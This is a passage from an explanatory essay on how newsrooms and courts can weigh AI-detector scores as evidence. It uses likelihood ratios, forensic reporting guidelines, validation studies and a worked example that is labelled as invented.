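A ban would discard good evidence along with bad. It would exclude Pangram's flag on an English abstract, which has a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or more, as well as a ScamAI flag on a war photograph. Courts and editors would then depend more on human specialists, who also make mistakes. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three people who routinely compare voices for Czech criminal cases. Judging Czech sentences by ear, one examiner recognised all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 cloned by a 2024 ElevenLabs system. The other caught all 16 clones but also called 11 of the 16 genuine sentences synthetic, so a "synthetic" verdict from that examiner had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Neither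 examiner was highly certain of any wrong answer. Two people are too few to show how examiners perform in general.

Journalists more often hold that a score may start an inquiry but never settle it. *TRIED* (2026), a set of criteria for detectors by anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS, describes detection as one part of a larger verification process. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* tells reporters to research an image further if a tool puts the probability of forgery at 70 per cent or more. GPTZero and Turnitin give their customers similar advice. The rule's main attraction is that an editor can follow it without knowing a tool's error rates. But it treats a flag with a ratio of 2 the same as one with a ratio of 4,700, and it can leave a case unresolved. *TRIED* acknowledges that when someone fabricates a private phone call, fact-checkers may have little to go on except a detector.

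Forensic speech scientists take a third view, that a score may carry as much weight as its measured likelihood ratio supports. Malinka and colleagues would let an expert use a score in an opinion only if the detector has been validated and calibrated under conditions like those of the case. Otherwise, they say, the origin of the recording should remain inconclusive. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts detector outputs into likelihood ratios and leaves the court to decide how large a ratio is enough.

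In practice, the journalists and the forensic scientists would usually agree. Almost none of the scores in the public disputes described so far came with a validation on similar material, so both groups would have let those scores prompt an inquiry and nothing more. They would disagree about well-tested uses, such as Pangram on English abstracts. The forensic scientists have the better argument there, because ignoring a measured ratio of several hundred distorts the evidence too.

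### Reporting a likelihood ratio

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline in 2015 on how experts should report the strength of their findings. It covers every forensic discipline and requires balance, logic, robustness and transparency.

Balance means assessing the findings under at least two competing accounts, such as "AI generated this clip" and "a phone camera recorded it". Logic means reporting how probable the findings are under each account, never how probable the accounts are. A display that reads "96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated" breaks this rule. Robustness means that the findings can withstand cross-examination. Transparency means that readers can follow the report's reasoning from the file to the conclusion. If an expert cannot assign a likelihood ratio, the guideline allows the expert to describe the findings but not to state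 their strength.

ENFSI also offers a scale of words for experts who prefer not to rely on numbers alone. The scale appears in the table beside flags from earlier cases.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's wording | Example of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support for either account | JustDone AI on any text |
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | ScamAI on altered war images (2) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | AI or Not on the same images (15) |
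| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Pangram on GPT-5 abstracts, at the upper limit of its false-positive rate (850) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Pangram on the same abstracts, at its measured rate (4,700) |

Verbal labels can mislead readers who forget the base rate. Hive's score for the Netanyahu café video has a likelihood ratio of at most 31, which counts as "moderate support" for a fake. But if a reader put the chance of a fake at 1 per cent before seeing the score, it could not make a fake likely.

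A likelihood ratio also applies only to the question that the expert tested. In the second part of Malinka and colleagues' study, one examiner used software from real casework to compare Czech recordings with known samples of each speaker. Genuine recordings got ratios from 3.1 to 388 in favour of the same speaker. Two of the four fully cloned ElevenLabs recordings got 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner did not flag either as synthetic, despite knowing that the set included fakes. The software measured whether the voices matched, so a good clone could get a high ratio. Likewise, a well-founded ratio for "AI generated this" does not measure whether the event took place.

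The examiner also missed three of four recordings in which ElevenLabs had generated only one of the four sentences. The ratio covered the whole recording, so the genuine sentences may have hidden the generated one. Testing each segment separately would help.

Forensic laboratories can work this way. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) says the institute has used likelihood ratios in all its departments since 2010. But in Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*, Lund, a researcher at the US standards agency, points out that two people can reason correctly and still reach substantially different ratios. "Which answer should you believe, if you're a juror?" Lund asks. Validation does not remove that problem, but its data let a second expert check the first expert's figure.

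### One validation from start to finish

In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), 13 specialists agreed on how to decide whether a voice-comparison system is good enough for a particular case. They said that the test recordings should reflect the speakers and recording conditions of the case. A practitioner who cannot obtain or produce such a test should not analyse the disputed recording.

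In *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) followed these recommendations for an Australian case. The published test closely resembles the one they ran before analysing the disputed calls.

1. They described the case material. Women with Australian accents had made all the calls from mobile phones to call centres, and the team found out how each centre had compressed its recordings.
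2. They found comparable speakers, using a database of 233 Australian women who had each taken part in at least two sessions, about a week or more apart.
3. They degraded the clean recordings to match. Software imitated the phone networks and three kinds of call-centre compression, and cut the recordings that stood in for the disputed calls to between 5 and 180 seconds of speech.
4. They kept training and testing apart. Recordings of 125 women trained part of the system, and the other 108 women provided the test. For each comparison, the team calibrated the system without the women involved in it.
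5. They ran every pair. Each combination of length and compression produced 108 comparisons of a woman with herself and 11,556 of two different women.

The team first rehearsed on male speakers, so that any changes to the system would not be tailored to the final test. It then summarised the results with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs)

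LR is the ratio that the system gave a pair, with values above 1 favouring the same speaker. A system that always answered 1 would provide no information and have a Cllr of exactly 1. Cllr penalises confident mistakes heavily, whereas accuracy would count them the same as narrow ones. For example, a same-speaker pair given a ratio of 1,000 contributes almost nothing to the average over same-speaker pairs, but one given 1/1,000 contributes a value of about 10.

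With 5 seconds of speech, the Cllr was between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the compression. With 90 seconds it was below 0.1. The test also showed that the system could credibly report ratios up to the hundreds for 5 seconds of speech, and up to the thousands in favour of the same speaker for 30 seconds or more. Under the consensus, a ratio of 50,000 for a 5-second call would be a probable sign of a mistake.

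This validation has weaknesses too. The team simulated the phone networks in software, and the lead practitioner had to judge whether the volunteers spoke enough like the callers. Some of the testers were also developing the system. But the team described these choices in enough detail for an opposing expert to challenge them, which nobody could do with Hive's score for the café video.

### Testing a detector the same way

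A similar test of Hive's detector would have started with authentic videos of people talking in cafés, filmed on phones with portrait mode on and off and posted to X. The testers would then have made synthetic videos of similar scenes, posted those to X too, and run both sets through the same version of the detector. They could have divided the share of synthetic videos flagged by the share of authentic videos flagged to get a likelihood ratio.

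Finding suitable fakes would be harder than finding suitable authentic videos. A voice examiner can usually say what kind of person might have made a disputed call, but a journalist rarely knows which generator a forger would have used, and forgers can switch generators to avoid detection. Malinka and colleagues accept that testers may only be able to approximate the method behind a fake.

Fortunately, the authentic files alone set a limit on what a flag can be worth. No detector can catch more than 100 per cent of fakes, so the likelihood ratio of a flag cannot exceed

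1 ÷ false-positive rate

If a detector flags 8 per cent of comparable authentic clips, a flag is at most 12.5 times as likely on a fake as on an authentic clip, whatever the forger used. Testers can measure this limit using only authentic clips, just as developers can set a threshold using only authentic images. A pass lacks this safeguard because its weight depends on how many fakes the detector misses, which a forger can influence.

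### When two detectors agree

Scottish criminal law requires evidence from at least two independent sources for each crucial fact, so a court cannot convict on the word of one witness. Ali borrowed this principle for the test described earlier, in which requiring two tools to agree greatly reduced false positives.

How much a second flag adds depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors each catch 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 8 per cent of authentic files, so that either is 10 times as likely to flag a fake as an authentic file. If their errors are independent, both are 100 times as likely to flag a fake. But if they were trained on the same data, the second might flag 95 per cent of the fakes that the first caught and 75 per cent of the authentic files that the first wrongly flagged. Both would then be only about 13 times as likely to flag a fake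 (10 × 0.95 ÷ 0.75).

Ali's full set of 4,000 images shows a milder version of this problem. Two of the open-source classifiers flagged AI images about 5 and 14 times as often as photographs, and these ratios multiply to about 73 before rounding. A third classifier rarely flagged anything, so nearly all agreement came from those two. At least two flags appeared on 69.5 per cent of the AI images and 1.65 per cent of the photographs, a measured ratio of about 42. Two flags appeared on 33 photographs, compared with about 19 if the errors had been independent.

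Choosing very different tools reduces shared false positives, but the tools also agree on fewer fakes. On the 400 images that Ali also ran through Hive, the two classifiers that agreed least often about fakes never flagged the same real photograph, but they both flagged only 7.5 per cent of the AI images.

Text detectors' errors can be closer to independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared an open model from Pangram, which was trained on examples, with a tool that measures how predictable text is. Of 1.77 million human-written pages, both wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Their misses of AI text overlapped more, so passing both detectors is weaker evidence of human writing than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The paper left a newer Pangram detector out of its estimate because it came from the same developer as the open model,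 and including it might have counted the same evidence twice.

Tools with different names can also depend on the same clue. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, three of the five combined detectors relied on very fine patterns in an image, which compression removes. An editor who ran all three on a compressed screenshot would in effect be repeating one unreliable test.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests grouping results from detectors that share training data or a weakness, and not counting agreement within a group as several witnesses. This comes closer to the Scottish rule than counting detectors does. Even detectors in different groups examine the same file, though, so a bad copy can mislead them all. A second camera angle or a message from the person who filmed the scene is an independent source in the ordinary sense.

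### Matching the proof to the action

Jia and colleagues, who work at Tencent's WeChat, also argue that the required proof should rise with the harm a mistake would do. They would use a sensitive detector to choose which files a person looks at first. Reducing a post's reach or its author's income would require better calibration and a human review, and a public accusation would require the strongest corroboration because it is so hard to undo.

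A formula that Negroni and colleagues use for court decisions can put numbers on these levels. Acting on a flag is justified if its likelihood ratio exceeds

(harm of acting on an authentic file ÷ harm of ignoring a fake) × (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the probability that the file is fake before the test. The harms in this table are invented.

| Action | Harm of acting wrongly, compared with ignoring a fake | Ratio needed if p is 10 per cent | Ratio needed if p is 1 per cent |
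|---|---|---|---|
| Spend an hour checking the file | One twentieth | 0.45 | 5 |
| Delay publication | Equal | 9 | 99 |
| Publicly call the file fake | Twenty times | 180 | about 2,000 |

A needed ratio below 1 means that the check is worthwhile even without a flag. AI or Not's ratio of 15 on altered war images would justify an hour's work in both columns, a delay in only one, and an accusation in neither. People will disagree about the harms, but an editor who has to write them down will at least notice that a wrongly accused photographer suffers more than a reporter who loses an hour.

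Jia and colleagues would also have detectors withhold an answer when the data give too little support. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, 32 of the system's 106 mistakes had scores within 0.1 of the threshold, while only 7 were confident errors, with scores above 0.9 or below 0.1. Declining to answer near the threshold would have avoided those 32 mistakes, but it would also have withheld some correct answers. A newsroom can do the same by reporting that it could not establish how a file was made.

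A verdict should also stay open to correction. Jia and colleagues recommend keeping the date, software version and calibration record with each result, and giving the accused a way to submit evidence. The record should then show why the new evidence did or did not change the decision.

### Detectors that work outside the laboratory

WITNESS's criteria concern the tools themselves. anlen and Wojciak drew them from cases that the organisation's rapid response force handled between March 2023 and April 2025, and from interviews with fact-checkers and forensic specialists. A detector should handle real-world files, explain its results, be accessible to its intended users, work fairly across populations, stay up to date, and fit in with other verification methods.

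The cases show how a file can differ from the data a detector was trained on. A walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war used different frequencies from the training audio, and the specialists' models gave inconclusive results. The tools failed on a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine because it was heavily compressed. Darker skin tones, combined with compression, made a Ghanaian politician's video harder to analyze. A fact-checker would have learned little about any of these files from a detector's average error rate.

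To make such limits visible, anlen and Wojciak propose a factsheet for each detector, covering its intended uses, limitations and test results. They want developers to describe training data only in general terms, because details could help forgers. They also want developers to announce updates and remove a tool from public use once they stop maintaining it.

These criteria would help an editor reject an unsuitable tool, but they set no minimum for the strength of a result. A detector could have an excellent factsheet, a low price and regular updates, and its flag could still have a likelihood ratio of 2. The criteria work best as a list of conditions that a validation should cover.

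### How people read a score

Even a sound likelihood ratio can fail if its readers misunderstand it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers or jurors who see a detection score or an AI label change their minds by as much as its likelihood ratio warrants. The existing evidence is indirect. Fact-checkers, who see more scores than most people, often told WITNESS that they had trouble interpreting them. Jia and colleagues warn that a label showing where a picture came from can lead viewers to assume that what the picture depicts is true.

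Forensic scientists have not settled how to explain likelihood ratios to lay people either. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop in 2025 on how users of forensic reports understand ratios and verbal scales, and plans to use the results in a scientific review. According to ENFSI's guideline, a juror who hears that findings give "weak support" to one account may take this as support for the other, although the findings point slightly towards the first. ENFSI therefore advises experts to name both accounts and add an explanation if confusion is likely.

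Until someone tests the alternatives, newsrooms have good reason to publish counts instead of a percentage. A statement such as "This tool also flags 8 in 100 genuine clips like this one" gives readers the false-positive rate and is hard to mistake for the probability that the clip is fake.

### A checklist applied to one video

Suppose an anonymous account posts a 40-second night video that seems to show a harbour official accepting an envelope of cash. The official says the video is AI-generated, and the city council will vote on harbour contracts in two days. A local newspaper fills in the following record. The case, tools and figures are invented.

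| Item | What the newspaper records |
|---|---|
| Tool | Detectors A and B, chosen before anyone uploads the video |
| Version | A 3.1 and B 7.0, both used on the same day with a threshold of 0.9 |
| File copy | The earliest copy found online, which a messaging app had compressed |
| Conditions tested | 100 authentic and 60 AI-generated night clips of similar scenes, sent through the same app |
| All results run | A flags the video and B passes it; the newspaper tested no other tools or copies |
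| Independent evidence | None yet |
| Wording | No verdict yet |

The test clips show what this split result is worth:

| Result | AI-generated clips (of 60) | Authentic clips (of 100) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag | 28 | 3 | 16 |
| Only A flags | 14 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Only B flags | 2 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Neither flags | 16 | 91 | 0.3 |

The newspaper counts each combination directly, so it doesn't have to assume that the detectors err independently. Taken separately, a flag from A has a ratio of 8.75 and a flag from B has a ratio of 12.5. Multiplying these would have given a ratio of 109 for two flags, about seven times what the test supports.

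The source is anonymous and the timing is suspicious, so the editor puts the chance of a fake at 20 per cent before the test. A ratio of 4.7 raises it to 54 per cent. But only five authentic clips produced the same split result, so the true share of authentic clips that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The probability of a fake could therefore be anywhere from 34 to 78 per cent. The newspaper should not call the video real or fake. If it has to mention the video before the vote, it can write, "We have not been able to establish whether this video is authentic."

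The reporters would do better to look for people who were at the harbour than to try a third detector. They find a crane operator who filmed the same handover from above, and they check that the original file is on the operator's phone among other videos from that night. Both videos show the same forklift passing at the same moment. If this evidence is 50 times as probable when the first video is authentic as when it is fake, the probability that it is fake falls from 54 per cent to about 2 per cent.

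The newspaper can now update its record and publish a finding: "A second video, filmed from a crane, shows the same handover. One of the two AI detectors we used flagged the first video, but it also flagged 8 of 100 genuine clips filmed in similar conditions. We found no other sign that AI was involved. We do not know what was in the envelope."
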